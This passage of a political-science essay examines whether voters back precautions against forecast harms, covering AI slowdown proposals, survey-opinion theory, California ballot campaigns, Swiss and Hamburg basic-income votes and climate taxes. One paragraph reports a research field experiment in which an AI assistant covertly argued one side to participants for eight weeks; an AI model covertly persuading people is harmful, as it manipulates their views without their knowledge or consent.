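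The Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, praised the sponsors but called for "a more measured approach". Casar told reporters that some people, including some in the tech industry, oppose a mandatory American pause without an international agreement. President Trump, who describes AI as a race the country must win, denounced a "globalist scheme to control" AI that same week. Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026) described the bill as unlikely to pass a Republican Congress, though some employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind endorsed it. Democrats will control both chambers from January, but Trump can veto what they pass.

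### Proposals to slow AI down

Other proposals would control the pace of development but still let companies build superintelligence eventually. The mildest is "Pacing the Frontier", a July 2026 letter that 1,224 employees of leading AI companies signed within about a day. The signers ask the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for deliberately pacing automated AI development. The proposal would not forbid or delay anything. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter.

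The signers argue that competition stops any company or country from slowing down alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares this problem to the prisoner's dilemma, since each lab might prefer that all of them slow down, but each loses if it slows down while its rivals carry on. Some critics saw the letter as a step toward international tyranny or a ploy for profit, while Soares thought it played down the danger. He compared it to a statement by engineers who know that a bridge may collapse but begin by praising the better commutes. Fortune (2026) called the letter's language careful and slightly vague, and that wording probably helped it attract so many signatures.

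Amodei's November proposal has stronger enforcement. He considers stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable" and wants a law with five elements for companies at or near the frontier. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) describes most of them. Companies would have to assess the risks whenever they start training a new frontier model or using one internally, and disclose serious incidents. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test the models, and the government could block a release or internal training if the risk to the public was unacceptable. Outside evaluators would work inside the companies with roughly the access of an employee.

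The remaining elements limit speed. The law would set capability thresholds and block models whose safety had not kept up. A company would also have to wait before using a significantly more capable model to improve the next one. This is meant to prevent full recursive self-improvement, where AI improves itself without human involvement. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, citing Reuters, gives the proposed wait as 60 to 90 days, compared with the 14 days that Anthropic has adopted voluntarily. A 90-day wait is a sizable part of the American lead over China, which Amodei puts at no more than six to twelve months in most cases. The plan therefore depends on export controls to keep advanced chips away from Chinese developers.

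Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, reports that Amodei's November essay was poorly received outside Anthropic. Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, had already disagreed with an earlier version in September, and Trump has dismissed calls for regulation. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with the September essay that a commercial race makes AI more dangerous but asks why the company winning that race should help to set its speed. Amodei partly answers this in the November essay, where he writes that nobody should trust large tech companies to regulate themselves and that one defector could put the public at risk. Sanders rejects easing off as too weak, arguing that a driver racing toward a cliff should hit the brakes.

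The precautionary view suggests that voters would support the ban more readily than the speed limit. Both would cost most households very little, at least if the ban spared existing tools. But voters dread a catastrophe and can easily see how a ban is supposed to prevent one. A 60-day wait before one model may help train another is much harder to picture, even if it is more likely to become law.

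## The view that people have no settled opinion about speculative futures

Both views so far assume that voters have an opinion about the danger. A more skeptical view is that most people have never thought about superintelligence, or about how machines will affect jobs in 2050, before they see a question about it in a poll or on a ballot, but they answer anyway. If that is right, a poll showing 65 percent support for a precaution is weak evidence that the public wants it, and many of the same people might say the opposite a month later.

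### Answers from people with no opinion

This view goes back to *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics* (1964) by the American political scientist Philip Converse. He used interviews in which researchers asked the same Americans the same policy questions three times over four years. On a typical question, only about 13 in 20 people took the same side two years later, compared with the 10 in 20 expected if everyone had tossed a coin. Converse estimated that about 18 in 20 members of Congress would have kept their position.

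Unstable answers alone are weak evidence that people lack opinions, because people do change their minds. But a person's answer in the first interview predicted the third answer just as well as the second answer did. If opinions had drifted gradually, the second answer should have predicted the third better. The only plausible explanation Converse found was that some people held a fixed opinion while everyone else answered at random each time. This "black and white" model fit the answers almost perfectly on one question, about whether government or private business should handle things like housing and electric power. It fit the other questions less well, probably because a few people had changed their minds.

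The model gives a rough estimate of how many people have an opinion at all. If a share *s* of the public holds a fixed view and the rest guess, the share on the same side both times is

*s* + (1 − *s*)/2

Setting this equal to 13/20 gives *s* = 0.3, so only about 30 percent had a real opinion on a typical question. If all of them supported a policy, a poll could find 65 percent in favor, because half of the other 70 percent would guess yes.

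Answers were less stable on subjects further from people's lives. People's answers about school desegregation and guaranteed jobs were more stable than their answers about foreign aid. The question about housing and electric power got the least stable answers, and fewer than a fifth of voters had a real opinion on it. Converse thought that most people had probably never considered it before and never would again, except in an interview. A question about pausing AI training runs above a certain number of operations would probably get similarly unstable answers.

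Converse found that party loyalty was far more stable than any view on policy, and he expected feelings about familiar social groups to be stable too. Likewise, dread of an AI catastrophe or distrust of large technology companies may be real and lasting even if an opinion about a particular AI bill is not.

### An answer as a sample of thoughts

Other scholars objected that people do have stable opinions and that vague survey questions measure them badly. In *A Simple Theory of the Survey Response*, Zaller and Feldman (1992) rejected both explanations. In their account, most people hold conflicting thoughts, or "considerations", about most issues and answer by averaging whichever ones come to mind. Recent thoughts come to mind more easily. Zaller used the same idea in a book that year, *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion*, which he later described as "mainly an organizational achievement"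 that drew on studies a decade or more old (Zaller 2012).

The evidence came partly from a 1987 survey in which people gave two interviews, a month apart. Some respondents had to say what the subject brought to mind before answering. About 75 percent of them showed at least some conflict over job guarantees, government services or aid to Black Americans. One respondent, a teacher, strongly favored more government spending in May because the schools were in crisis. In June the same teacher wanted cuts because the government was too big, and did not mention schools. Under Converse's model, the teacher would count as having no opinion, but the teacher seems to have had at least two opinions, one about schools and one about the size of government.

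The order of questions can also change which thoughts come to mind. In a Cold War experiment that Zaller and Feldman describe, 37 percent of Americans were willing to let communist reporters into the United States. When the interviewer first asked whether American reporters should be allowed into Russia, the figure was 73 percent. Informed people also show effects like this.

Question wording should especially affect opinions about distant or technical harms. Someone who drives to work has many thoughts about gasoline prices, and a pollster's wording will not displace them all. Someone who has never thought about superintelligence may have only the thought that the question supplies, and a question about a predicted harm has to describe the harm. Asking about a ban on AI "that could escape human control" suggests a large *h*, while asking about a ban on AI "that could cure diseases" suggests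 a large *c*. Respondents can't check either description against their own experience.

Opinions about speculative futures also depend more on politicians and experts. In Zaller's model of persuasion, a person must first receive a message, which depends on how closely they follow politics, and then accept it, which depends on their party loyalties and values. Most people don't know how their values apply to a new subject, so they have little reason to resist a message from their own side.

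### How support changes during a campaign

If early answers are this shallow, a campaign should change them easily. *Do Californians really cool on ballot measures as the election approaches?* (Christopher, 2019) analyzed 80 California measures on which the Public Policy Institute of California had polled likely voters since 1998. Net support, meaning the yes share minus the no share, fell by an average of 6.6 percentage points a month, equivalent to about 3 voters in 100 switching from yes to no each month. It fell for 71 percent of the measures and rose for the rest. In elections held outside the November general election, the typical fall was more than 10 points.

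Jarvis (2013), in *Where Did They Go*, tested the common belief that a California proposition polling below 50 percent at the start rarely wins, and found it "surprisingly accurate" for the measures the Field Poll covered from 1997 to 2010.

Swiss pollsters also expect popular initiatives to lose support. In its *1. SRG trend survey on the federal vote of 27 September 2026* (2026), gfs.bern rated a food initiative's prospects as difficult, although the two sides were tied, because initiatives tend to lose support. The size of the loss varies a lot. Swissinfo's *Poll shows waning support for green economy initiative* reported that support for the 2016 proposal had fallen 10 points in four weeks while opposition had risen 14. According to Swissinfo, two food initiatives in 2018 each lost about a third of their supporters between August and September, but a 2020 initiative on corporate responsibility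 lost only six points in a month.

One of the steepest falls in support came in 2025, for a citizens' service initiative. Schena (2025), in *2nd SRG trend survey on the federal vote of 30 November 2025*, found 32 percent support, 16 points lower than in the previous poll. LeeWas (2025), a rival pollster, found that support had dropped 23 points to 28 percent. These falls are much larger than the Californian average, but they are individual cases, and the Californian average includes popular measures such as bonds.

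The subject of the debate tends to change as the vote approaches. People first think about the problem an initiative would solve, and opponents later raise its possible bad consequences (Swissinfo, 2024). About 60 percent of the people polled on an environmental responsibility initiative agreed that Switzerland should conserve natural resources to protect the foundations of life, but Swissinfo reported that most feared the effects of the proposed solution. Both answers may have been sincere, since the first concerned the size of *h* and the second concerned *c*.

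Bond measures are an exception. Christopher found that support for them rose slightly during campaigns and that 82 percent of them passed. The likely reason is that bonds rarely face well-funded opponents. Swiss government proposals also tend to gain support, though a change to the civilian service law in 2026 lost four points between polls. Initiatives can still pass after losing support. Support for an extra monthly pension payment had dropped eight points to 53 percent by ten days before the vote in March 2024, but the initiative passed. The University of Zurich's *Abstimmungsmonitor Juni 2024* (2024) calls this success "historic".

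In 27 US state elections on banning same-sex marriage that had at least two polls, the Haas Jr. Fund found no average change in support during the campaign. Most voters already knew what they thought about marriage, and the question concerned a group of people they could picture. This fits Converse's finding about which opinions last.

The Californian data fit the simplest version of this view poorly. If voters were guessing at random, support would drift in both directions, but it usually falls. Christopher also found that measures with many undecided voters in early polls were no more likely than others to lose support or fail. Zaller's account fits both results better, because people who give a firm answer may still be ambivalent, and a no campaign gives them new reasons to say no.

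### Proposition 37

In November 2012, Californians voted on Proposition 37, a popular initiative to require labels on genetically engineered food. It was only partly about predicted harms, because the yes campaign stressed the right to know what is in food, according to IVN's *Prop 37 Regulating GMO Labeling Likely to Fail*. Opponents called the measure badly written and warned that it would cost consumers money.

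Supporters of California's Proposition 37 began far ahead. The Los Angeles Times' *Prop. 37 is in dead heat amid ad blitz* reports that 61 percent were in favor in the paper's September poll with the University of Southern California (USC). Polls by the California Business Roundtable and Pepperdine University had shown a two-to-one lead for much of the previous six months. Genetic Literacy Project's *Support for California Prop 37 slipping* (2012) reports that this lead had narrowed to 48 to 40 by mid-October.

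| 2012 | Poll | Yes (%) | No (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 17–23 | USC/Los Angeles Times | 61 | 25 |
| Mid-October | Business Roundtable/Pepperdine | 48 | 40 |
| Late October | USC/Los Angeles Times | 44 | 42 |
| Shortly before the vote | Business Roundtable/Pepperdine | 39 | over 50 |
| November 6 | Result | 48.6 | 51.4 |

The last Pepperdine figure comes from In These Times' *Monsanto's Millions Turn the Tide Against GMO Labeling Effort*. The final count, 6,088,713 yes to 6,442,370 no, comes from the ballot record *Genetically Engineered Foods. Labeling* (2012). The Pepperdine poll understated the yes vote. If the last USC poll was accurate and no decided voters switched sides, the undecided voters split about two to one against the measure.

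Opponents of California's Proposition 37 raised at least $45 million and supporters about $8 million, according to Genetic Literacy Project's *Genetically Modified* (2012). Common Dreams' *Big Agriculture Bankrolls Defeat California's Proposition 37* (2012) puts the supporters' total at $9.2 million. The seed company Monsanto gave opponents $8.1 million. Opponents spent nearly $27 million on advertising, while supporters relied mostly on social media and volunteers.

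The timing of the fall suggests that the advertising mattered, as does a survey of Californians by the economist Jayson Lusk and colleagues. In *Prop 37 Appears to Be Losing Support*, Lusk (2012) reported that people reacted much more to negative ads than to positive ones, and that their support depended on how much they expected the labels to cost. The size of the collapse still surprised him. Experiments by Dyck and Pearson-Merkowitz, which The Journalist's Resource summarizes, also suggest that it is easier to persuade people to vote no than yes. The first surveyed 956 Massachusetts voters a week before the 2012 election about measures on their own ballot.

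Michele Simon, who worked for the yes campaign, blamed "Lies, Dirty Tricks, and $45 million" for the defeat of Proposition 37. Biofortified's *Why did Proposition 37 fail* (2012) disputes her explanation. No study could compare California with a California that saw no ads. The measure led by 36 points in September, and at the average rate of decline its lead would have shrunk by about 10 points by election day, leaving it an easy win. Instead, the lead fell by about 39 points. Voters' ordinary second thoughts can't explain a fall that large, although a weak text or a fear of higher prices may have made the ads more effective.

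The case also weakens the argument that voters will accept a precaution because it seems free. The label seemed free in September, but by November opponents were calling it a hidden food tax, and the yes side had too little money to answer. A ban on superintelligence would also seem free to most households, but that could change if opponents ran advertisements about the medicines it might delay.

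### Following people they trust

Voters may not need a detailed opinion to vote sensibly. The political scientist Arthur Lupia found in a 1994 study of California's votes on insurance reform that poorly informed voters who knew where the insurance companies stood voted much like well-informed ones. They could judge how a measure would affect them by who supported it. Swiss voters use party recommendations in the same way.

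*The Dynamics of Public Opinion in Direct Democracy Campaigns* (Petitpas and Sciarini, 2025) tracked voters over the last 40 days before four votes, two in California and two in Switzerland. Each day, the researchers interviewed a new random group from a larger panel. They asked what each person's preferred party recommended and whether the person agreed with six arguments, three from each side, without saying who had made them. Knowledge of the parties' recommendations and of the arguments rose in all four campaigns, and people who knew more were more likely to vote in line with their party and with their own views on the arguments.

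How much people learned depended heavily on the subject. By the end, about 80 percent knew their party's position on a Swiss climate law that the parties had fought over, but just over half knew it on a technical change to the taxation of multinational companies. In California, most people still gave the wrong answer or no answer the day before the vote.

Proposition 26, a 2022 measure on sports betting in tribal casinos, shows how people vote without a party recommendation. The Democratic Party took no position, and few of its supporters noticed. Only 38 percent of voters cast a vote that matched their views on the arguments, partly because the researchers counted undecided people and those with mixed views as inconsistent. On a rival betting measure, 63 percent voted as their party recommended, although most could not say what it had recommended. Some probably shared the party's values,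 and others may have voted no out of caution.

A late cue can also change opinions that looked settled. In South Dakota, Republican support for an abortion rights amendment fell from 46 percent in May to 26 percent in a later poll by South Dakota News Watch. In California in 2022, support for Proposition 30, a tax on very high incomes, fell from 49 to 41 percent within weeks. CalMatters' *Where do the voters stand?* links the fall to ads about the popular governor's opposition. It is unclear whether voters in such cases are learning or just following the cue. Petitpas and Sciarini cite one experiment in which information moved people away from their party's position, and another, on a California initiative, in which the party's position outweighed the information.

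Cues on AI are more confusing than cues on insurance. The voters Lupia studied could assume that insurers opposed any measure that would cost insurers money. Technology executives disagree about slowing AI down, and a voter who wants strict rules will find that Sanders supports a permanent ban and Marcus opposes one. If the parties take clear sides, voters will have an easier choice, but the result will reflect party loyalty more than what people think of the forecast.

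### Where the three views disagree

These views predict different things, and past votes can test most of them.

| Question | Voters refuse to pay now | Voters restrict early | Voters have no settled opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can a forecast win a vote? | Rarely, unless the harm is near or voters trust whoever must prevent it | Yes, if the harm seems catastrophic and the restriction seems free | It can win an early poll, but the campaign decides the vote |
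| Does it matter who pays? | Yes, a visible cost to households is the main obstacle | Yes, voters will gladly put the cost on companies | Only as much as the campaigns make them think about it |
| Must harm come first? | Usually, because people reward relief more than prevention | No, a ban is easier before people use the technology | An accident helps while people remember it |
| Do polls predict votes? | Only if the question states the cost | Mostly, because the fear behind the answers is real | Poorly, and early polls overstate support for initiatives |

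Votes and polls can't settle what makes early action legitimate. If people reject a precaution mainly because they doubt the government's promises, an elected government might still be justified in adopting it, as long as voters can remove that government later. Those who expect the public to want early bans can point to majority support as a mandate, but Sunstein objects that a majority may overlook what it is giving up. And if most people have no settled opinion, neither a poll nor a single vote is strong evidence that they consented. Legitimacy would then depend on the procedure, including whether citizens heard both sides before deciding and could reverse the rule if the forecast proved wrong.

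## Does a forecast of lost jobs win votes for basic income?

A basic income is a regular payment from the state to everybody, whether or not they have or want a job. Supporters give several arguments for it, including a forecast that machines will take over so much work that many people can no longer live on wages. Swiss voters rejected a basic income in 2016, and Hamburg voters rejected a small trial of one in 2025, both by a wide margin. The vote totals don't show why, since a voter can be sure that the jobs will go and still think a monthly payment to everyone is a bad way to prepare.

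### An article without an amount

The Swiss campaign goes back to a 2008 film about basic income by Enno Schmidt, a German filmmaker, and Daniel Häni, a café owner from Basel, according to Social Europe (2016). A nonpartisan committee launched the popular initiative in 2012 and submitted it the next year with about 126,000 signatures. The initiative would have added a three-sentence article to the constitution (Bundesversammlung, *Bundesbeschluss über die Volksinitiative «Für ein bedingungsloses Grundeinkommen»*, 2015). The article would have required the federal government to introduce an unconditional basic income, meant to let the whole population live in dignity and take part in public life, and left the amount and funding to a later law.

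So the vote did not set the amount. The campaigners suggested 2,500 francs a month for adults and 625 for children, but BBC's *Switzerland basic income* (2016) described the 2,500 francs for every adult, then worth $2,555, as part of the proposal itself.

*Fragen und Antworten zum bedingungslosen Grundeinkommen* (2016), which the Bundesamt für Sozialversicherungen (Federal Social Insurance Office) issued two months before the vote, puts the cost of the suggestion at 208 billion francs a year, or about 35 percent of Swiss GDP. Under the campaigners' model, the state would cover 128 billion of this by keeping the first 2,500 francs of everybody's monthly earnings and paying them back as basic income. The payment would also replace benefits worth 55 billion. The government calculated that raising the remaining 25 billion through value-added tax would increase the rate by eight percentage points.

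A person who earned 4,000 francs a month would still end up with 4,000. A person who earned 2,000 francs in a part-time job would give up the whole wage and receive 2,500, the same as someone who stayed at home. In *Illusionäres (Grundeinkommen)* (2016), the Swiss business federation economiesuisse asked why anyone would keep such a job. The government expected many people to quit, which would shrink the 128 billion francs collected from wages. The campaigners replied that people want more than the minimum and would work more happily if they could choose work that meant something to them.

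The model would also have raised less money if the forecast of lost jobs had come true, because more than 60 percent of its funding came out of wages. If machines took half of all jobs, and those jobs paid about as much as the rest, roughly 64 of the 128 billion francs from wages would disappear and the gap would grow from 25 to 89 billion. The campaigners did suggest extra taxes, on consumption and financial transactions for example, but these would then have had to raise far more than 25 billion.

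### Robots in the streets of Zurich

The campaigners were good at getting attention. They tipped eight million five-centime coins, one for each resident, onto the square in front of parliament, and later handed out a thousand ten-franc notes to commuters at Zurich's main station (Gsteiger 2019, *Kein Ja, aber breite Diskussionen zur Vision eines Grundeinkommens*). BIEN (2016), an international network of basic income supporters, announced a march of more than 100 dancing "robots" through Zurich on 30 April 2016. The organizers' message was that robots were happy to work for humans but did not want to ruin them by taking their jobs.

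Forecasts of lost jobs were easy to find that spring. At a Zurich conference a month before the vote, David Bosshart, who ran a Swiss research institute, predicted that robots and AI would make more than half of all jobs redundant within twenty years (Citizen's Income Trust, *Highlights of a conference on the future of work in Zurich*). Skidelsky (2016), in *Basic Income Revisited*, estimated that up to a third of jobs were at risk and expected the issue of basic income to return for that reason, however lopsided the result of the vote.

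Yet the campaign did not really present automation as a harm. Che Wagner, its spokesman, told the BBC, "It's great that we have fewer jobs", because people could then do what they wanted. He also argued that a basic income would give value to unpaid care and housework. Someone who heard this might reasonably see the payment as a way to enjoy the benefits of automation rather than as insurance against a disaster.

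The government, which opposed the proposal, responded to the forecast by saying that earlier industrial revolutions had produced growth and new kinds of jobs in the long run. It said education and retraining should help workers adapt, and unemployment insurance could support them in the meantime. economiesuisse accepted that some industries might lose jobs for good but said that Swiss companies kept creating new ones. Luzi Stamm of the right-wing Swiss People's Party raised a different objection, telling the BBC that a basic income might work on an island but was impossible in a country with open borders.

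The lower house rejected the initiative by 146 votes to 14. Philipp Hadorn, a Social Democrat, told the Swiss Parliament that his colleagues had missed a chance to draft a counter-proposal, so voters who wanted something milder had no alternative. Only the Greens and the small Pirate Party recommended a yes. On 5 June 2016, 76.9 percent of voters said no, and the initiative lost in every canton. The yes vote was highest in the city canton of Basel-Stadt, at 36.0 percent, and lowest in rural Appenzell Innerrhoden, at 12.6 percent. Häni had expected a yes vote of about 15 percent nationwide and called the result "fabulous and sensational", as Fortune (2016) reported.

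### What Swiss voters gave as their reasons

The polling firm gfs.bern telephoned 1,513 eligible voters in the two weeks after the vote. Colombo, De Rocchi and colleagues analyzed the answers in *Analyse der eidgenössischen Abstimmung vom 5. Juni 2016* (2016).

Even among people who voted yes, only 22 percent mentioned job losses from technology when the interviewer asked for their reasons, and 9 percent mentioned them first. Since yes voters were 23 percent of the total, about one voter in twenty both supported the initiative and gave the forecast as a reason. More yes voters wanted social justice and less inequality (40 percent) or criticized how the economy shapes people's lives (37 percent). The most common specific reason, at 46 percent, was that the idea was a good one or deserved a discussion. Colombo and colleagues think that many supporters were not really trying to introduce a basic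 income. That fits an earlier survey reported in BIEN's *SWITZERLAND*, in which 3 percent of Swiss respondents thought that a basic income would follow the referendum and 56 percent thought it would never come.

The interviewers also read out arguments from the campaign and asked whether people agreed with them.

| Argument | Yes voters who agreed (%) | No voters who agreed (%) |
|---|---|---|
| A basic income is a sensible answer to future job losses from digitalization | 78 | 18 |
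| It would give value to unpaid family work and volunteering | 89 | 25 |
| It is impossible to fund | 22 | 88 |
| It would remove the incentive to work | 14 | 86 |
| It would harm Switzerland to go it alone | 36 | 65 |

Most yes voters accepted the automation argument once they heard it, but fewer than a quarter had raised it themselves. A poll that asked only about that argument would have found a lot of apparent support for protection against automation, but much of it would have come from people who voted yes for other reasons.

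People who voted no gave more focused reasons. Of them, 59 percent doubted that the country could pay for a basic income, and 56 percent thought it would weaken the incentive to work. The campaigners had published a funding plan, so the doubt about money was partly doubt about that plan.

Nor did a person's position in the labor market matter much, as household income, occupation and education made no significant difference. Political views did matter, with 56 percent of Green supporters and 39 percent of Social Democrats voting yes, compared with 9 percent of supporters of the pro-business Liberals. Even among voters who placed themselves on the far left, only 49 percent voted yes. Support was highest among voters in their thirties, forties and fifties, at 27 or 28 percent, and lowest among those over 70, at 10 percent. Only 22 percent of voters under 30 voted yes, although they would spend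 the longest in the labor market Bosshart was describing. That figure is rough because the survey reached just 76 of them.

Only 5 percent of those who had voted could not say what the initiative was about, and no more than 4 percent on either side gave no reason for their vote. Status quo bias can explain some of the no vote, but it mainly affects people who are unsure, and few of these voters seem to have been unsure.

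After the same vote, researchers in Bern ran a conjoint experiment on different versions of a basic income (Bühlmann, Dermont and colleagues, 2016, *Entscheidmotive in den Abstimmungen vom 28. Februar und vom 5. Juni 2016*). They tested 2,502 users of a voting advice website, who were mostly male and leaned left, and a more representative online sample of 1,029. In the second group, the size of the payment made no difference to the choices of people who voted no. Excluding foreigners who had lived in Switzerland for less than ten years increased a version's appeal to them the most. People who voted yes also preferred versions with that kind of limit.

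The two surveys seem to disagree about immigration, because hardly any no voters raised it unprompted in the telephone interviews. They may not have liked to mention foreigners to an interviewer, or they may have cared about immigration only when a choice between two versions brought it up. *Citizens' Opinions about Basic Income Proposals Compared*, a 2020 article by Stadelmann-Steffen and Dermont, two of the Bern researchers, compared Swiss and Finnish opinion. It found little demand, at least in Switzerland, for a low payment that replaced existing benefits, the version Finland was discussing at the time.

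### Hamburg turns down a trial

A trial should be easier to accept than a new article in the constitution, because it costs less, it ends, and it lets people who doubt that a basic income would work find out. On 12 October 2025, Hamburg voted on whether the city should pay a basic income to 2,000 randomly chosen residents for three years. The monthly payment in 2025 would have been €1,346 plus health insurance, minus any other income, according to *Voters in Hamburg, Germany decline to experiment with basic income by referendum*, an article on Basic Income Today, a site that supports the idea. The city's constitutional court had stopped the campaign's first attempt in 2023, at the request of the center-left government.

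Hamburg's proposed basic income trial lost on 12 October 2025 by 357,619 votes to 212,680, or 62.7 to 37.3 percent (Statistisches Amt für Hamburg und Schleswig-Holstein, *Endgültige Ergebnisse der Volksentscheide "Hamburg testet Grundeinkommen" und "Hamburger Zukunftsentscheid" am 12.10.2025*, 2025). It also fell about 50,000 yes votes short of the approval quorum. Voters passed a stricter climate law on the same day, so they were not rejecting every proposal.

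Cost alone explains this result poorly. Without deductions for recipients' other income, the payments would have totaled about €97 million over three years, or €74 per eligible voter. Health insurance and research would have added to that, and the deductions would have reduced it. Most households would not have noticed the cost. Yet the yes share was barely higher than the 36 percent that Basel-Stadt, another prosperous city, had given to a full basic income nine years earlier. The comparison proves little by itself, because the two electorates differ in many ways and Basel was Häni's home town, but it suggests that shrinking the proposal from a national system to 2,000 people won few extra votes.

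The opponents' case helps to explain why. The *Überparteilicher Wahlaufruf*, a cross-party appeal published by the business association AGA, argues that work is a way of taking part in society, and that paying people to work less is the wrong incentive when employers can't find enough staff. It adds that a city has no power to settle the question, so the trial would be expensive and useless. If paying people who choose not to work is wrong in principle, neither a smaller scheme nor any trial result would make it right.

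The trial the campaigners designed had little to do with automation. They wanted to select residents at random, rather than choose bank clerks or drivers whose jobs looked doubtful. The trial could have shown how people behave with a guaranteed income when jobs are plentiful, but not how a city copes when the jobs have gone. In 2016 the Swiss government had made a similar complaint about pilot projects abroad, which it thought were too local, and often paid too little, to show much about a national system. Opponents of the trial could also point to an existing shortage of workers in October 2025, while a shortage of work was still mostly a forecast.

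### The people whose jobs are at risk

Research from the years after the Swiss vote mostly found that the forecast did not win over even the workers whose jobs were most likely to be automated. Dermont and Weisstanner (2020), in *Automation and the Future of the Welfare State*, used a large European survey from 2016 and found that workers at higher risk of automation were no more supportive of a basic income than others.

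That could mean that those workers did not know about the risk. Baobao Zhang, a political scientist, tested this in *No Rage Against the Machines* (2019) with three survey experiments. She told some American workers how automation was affecting jobs and how it was likely to affect them in future. They became more convinced that automation threatened American jobs, but their views on welfare, trade and immigration did not change. This tests the effect of a forecast more directly than any referendum does, because Zhang changed what workers believed and then checked whether their policy views changed too.

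In a Spanish study, *Technological Risk and Policy Preferences*, Gallego and colleagues (2022) found that people who felt threatened by new technology favored policies that would slow it down over policies that would compensate people who lose out. A plausible reason is that people who like their jobs want to keep them and would find a monthly payment a poor substitute.

All three studies collected their data before ChatGPT existed, when routine factory and back-office jobs seemed most at risk. Lawyers and programmers have gained reasons to worry since 2019, and they may react differently.

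*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026) describes a more recent American field experiment in which an AI assistant covertly argued for one side. The researchers tracked participants' opinions every week, including on basic income, and found only a small effect. This suggests that most people hold real opinions on such questions, because eight weeks of one-sided argument should otherwise have shifted their answers easily.

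The wording in that experiment also shows how much a poll on basic income can differ from a referendum on it. One question asks whether the federal government should give every American enough each month for basic shelter, healthcare and food. Another proposes about $1,500 a month for all adult citizens, and a third asks whether every citizen should have a guaranteed income. None of them mentions machines or taxes, although funding was the reason Swiss no voters gave most often. The questions suit an experiment that needs to detect changes in attitude, but they leave out most of what decided the Swiss referendum.

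### Disbelief or dislike

In the Swiss survey, three quarters of no voters rejected the statement that a basic income is a sensible answer to job losses from digitalization. Colombo and colleagues point out that these voters may have doubted that the jobs would disappear, or may have believed it and disliked the remedy. The survey can't cleanly separate the two.

Most of the other evidence suggests that the obstacle is dislike of the remedy. Swiss who voted no mainly objected to how the payment would be funded and how it would affect the incentive to work. Hamburg's voters rejected a version that would have cost them very little and ended after three years. The workers in Zhang's study came to believe the forecast but did not want a different policy. In terms of the earlier inequality, these voters seem to have thought that *r* was low, or that *c* included damage to the habit of working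 as well as taxes.

Disbelief in the forecast probably played some part. Swiss voters who thought it was nonsense may not have bothered to say so, because the question was about a payment. Official reassurance that new jobs always follow may also have made the issue seem less urgent. But even if the campaign had convinced everyone that robots would take jobs, it would still have had to explain how to fund the payment.

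### Income support before the losses

Basic income is a particularly expensive precaution because it pays everybody from the first day, whether or not the forecast comes true. A payment that began only when job losses passed a set level would cost little until then, and it would go to people who had lost work through no fault of their own. Swiss and Hamburg voters did not have that option. It should meet both of the main Swiss objections better than a universal payment does, but voters would have to trust a later government to start the payments, and the American experiments on delayed benefits suggest that many would not.

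A tax on AI companies, with the revenue set aside for displaced workers, would answer the question about funding, and unlike the Swiss plan it would bring in more money as machines replaced wages. Jacobs and Matthews found that reserving a tax's revenue in a separate fund raised support, which favors this design. But the tax would not address the concern about work incentives that 56 percent of Swiss no voters had. If the proceeds went to everyone unconditionally, idleness would probably become an issue in the campaign again.

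That objection should weaken as jobs disappear, because there is little point in protecting the incentive to look for work that does not exist. Support for a basic income may therefore grow after the losses, when people can see neighbors who want jobs and can't get them. Campaigners who want the money in place beforehand would do better to ask for a fund or a trigger than for the payment itself, and a frightening forecast of job losses is unlikely to win them much support.

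## Does it matter who pays? Climate votes

Climate policy is a better test than basic income of whether cost decides these votes, because many people disliked the basic income payment itself. Governments and campaigners have proposed several ways to pay for much the same climate goal, and the same electorates have voted on them repeatedly. If voters mainly refuse to pay now to prevent a predicted harm, they should reject a fuel tax, accept a tax on somebody else and readily approve a distant goal that costs nothing yet.

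Some of these votes were about targets and others about instruments. A target is a date by which a country or city must cut its emissions to a set level, often net zero, where it releases no more greenhouse gas than forests, oceans or machines take up. An instrument is a tax, subsidy or ban that reduces emissions. Voters can usually estimate what an instrument will cost them, but they can infer from a target only that somebody will pay something later.

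| Vote | Climate policy | Who would visibly pay | Support for the policy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switzerland, March 2015 | Replace value-added tax with a tax on non-renewable energy | Everybody who buys energy | 8 |
| Washington State, November 2016 | Carbon tax, with cuts in other taxes | Drivers and households, partly repaid | 41 |
| Washington State, November 2018 | Carbon fee to fund clean energy | Drivers and households | 43 |
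| Switzerland, June 2021 | CO2 Act, with higher charges on fuel and flights | Drivers, tenants and travelers, partly repaid | 48.4 |
| Switzerland, June 2023 | Net zero by 2050, with subsidies | The federal budget | 59.1 |
| Washington State, November 2024 | Keep an existing carbon market | Fuel companies, then drivers | 62 |
| Switzerland, February 2025 | Bring the economy within natural limits in ten years | Not stated | About 30 |
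| Hamburg, October 2025 | Net zero by 2040 instead of 2045 | Not stated | 53.2 |
| Switzerland, November 2025 | Tax on inheritances above 50 million francs | Multimillionaires | 21.7 |
| Switzerland, March 2026 | Climate fund of 0.5 to 1 percent of GDP a year | Not stated | 29.3 |

### Costs that households can see

The energy tax proposed in Switzerland in 2015 had the most visible cost and the worst result. The Green Liberals, a small centrist party, wanted to replace value-added tax with a tax on oil, gas and other non-renewable energy that raised the same amount. At first, households would not have paid more in total on average. But as people used less energy, the rate would have had to keep rising to bring in the same revenue. The basic income campaign's funding model had a similar problem.

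The economist Stefano Carattini and colleagues analyzed that vote in *Green Taxes in a Post-Paris World* (2017). They found that people were less likely to support the tax if they thought it would be unfair to some households, hurt Swiss companies or not work. Most people would have preferred the government to spend the revenue on the environment.

The researchers also ran a survey experiment that told people what an economic model predicted for different carbon taxes. People who learned that a tax would cut emissions cared less about reserving the money for green projects. Returning the revenue equally to everybody became one of the most popular designs once people saw its predicted effects. Richer households use more energy, so they would pay more in tax than they got back, while most poorer households would gain money.

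*Overcoming Public Resistance to Carbon Taxes*, a 2018 review by Carattini, Carvalho and Fankhauser, draws on research from many countries. People object that the tax will cost them too much, fall hardest on the poor and damage the economy. They also doubt that higher prices change behavior, and suspect that the government just wants the money. The last two objections are doubts about *r*, the share of the harm that the policy would prevent. The review recommends starting with a low rate or a trial period, publishing evidence of the results, and either reserving the revenue for climate projects or paying it back.

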